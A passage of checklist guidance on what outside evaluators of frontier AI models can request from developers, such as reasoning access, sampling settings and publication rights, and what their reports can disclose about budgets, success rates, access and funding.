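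- **Control of the sampling method and token probabilities**, or a written statement of the settings that the company uses.
- **The readable reasoning and the company's best agent software.** According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking tests when its software preserved the relevant parts of a long history. The company now shares such guidance with evaluators, and has given METR and Apollo access to reasoning since GPT-5.
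- **The developer's own attempts per task**, including failures, for any result that the evaluator will compare with theirs.
- **Written permission** to test and publish, with a limit on how long the company can delay publication.

In the report, the evaluator can disclose:

- **The claim under test**, and whether it concerns a typical user, a patient attacker or a comparison between models.
- **The budget in full.** OpenAI recommends listing turns, tokens, attempts, elapsed time and cost, as well as the expected cost per success where it applies.
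- **Successes and attempts for every task**, with an upper bound where all attempts failed.
- **The access received**, with dates, model version, safeguards, rate limits and spend caps.
- **What the evaluator requested and did not receive**, separating a documented refusal from a guess about the company's reasons.
- **Funding, credits and the company's right to review the text.**
- **Whether the score was still rising at the largest budget.**
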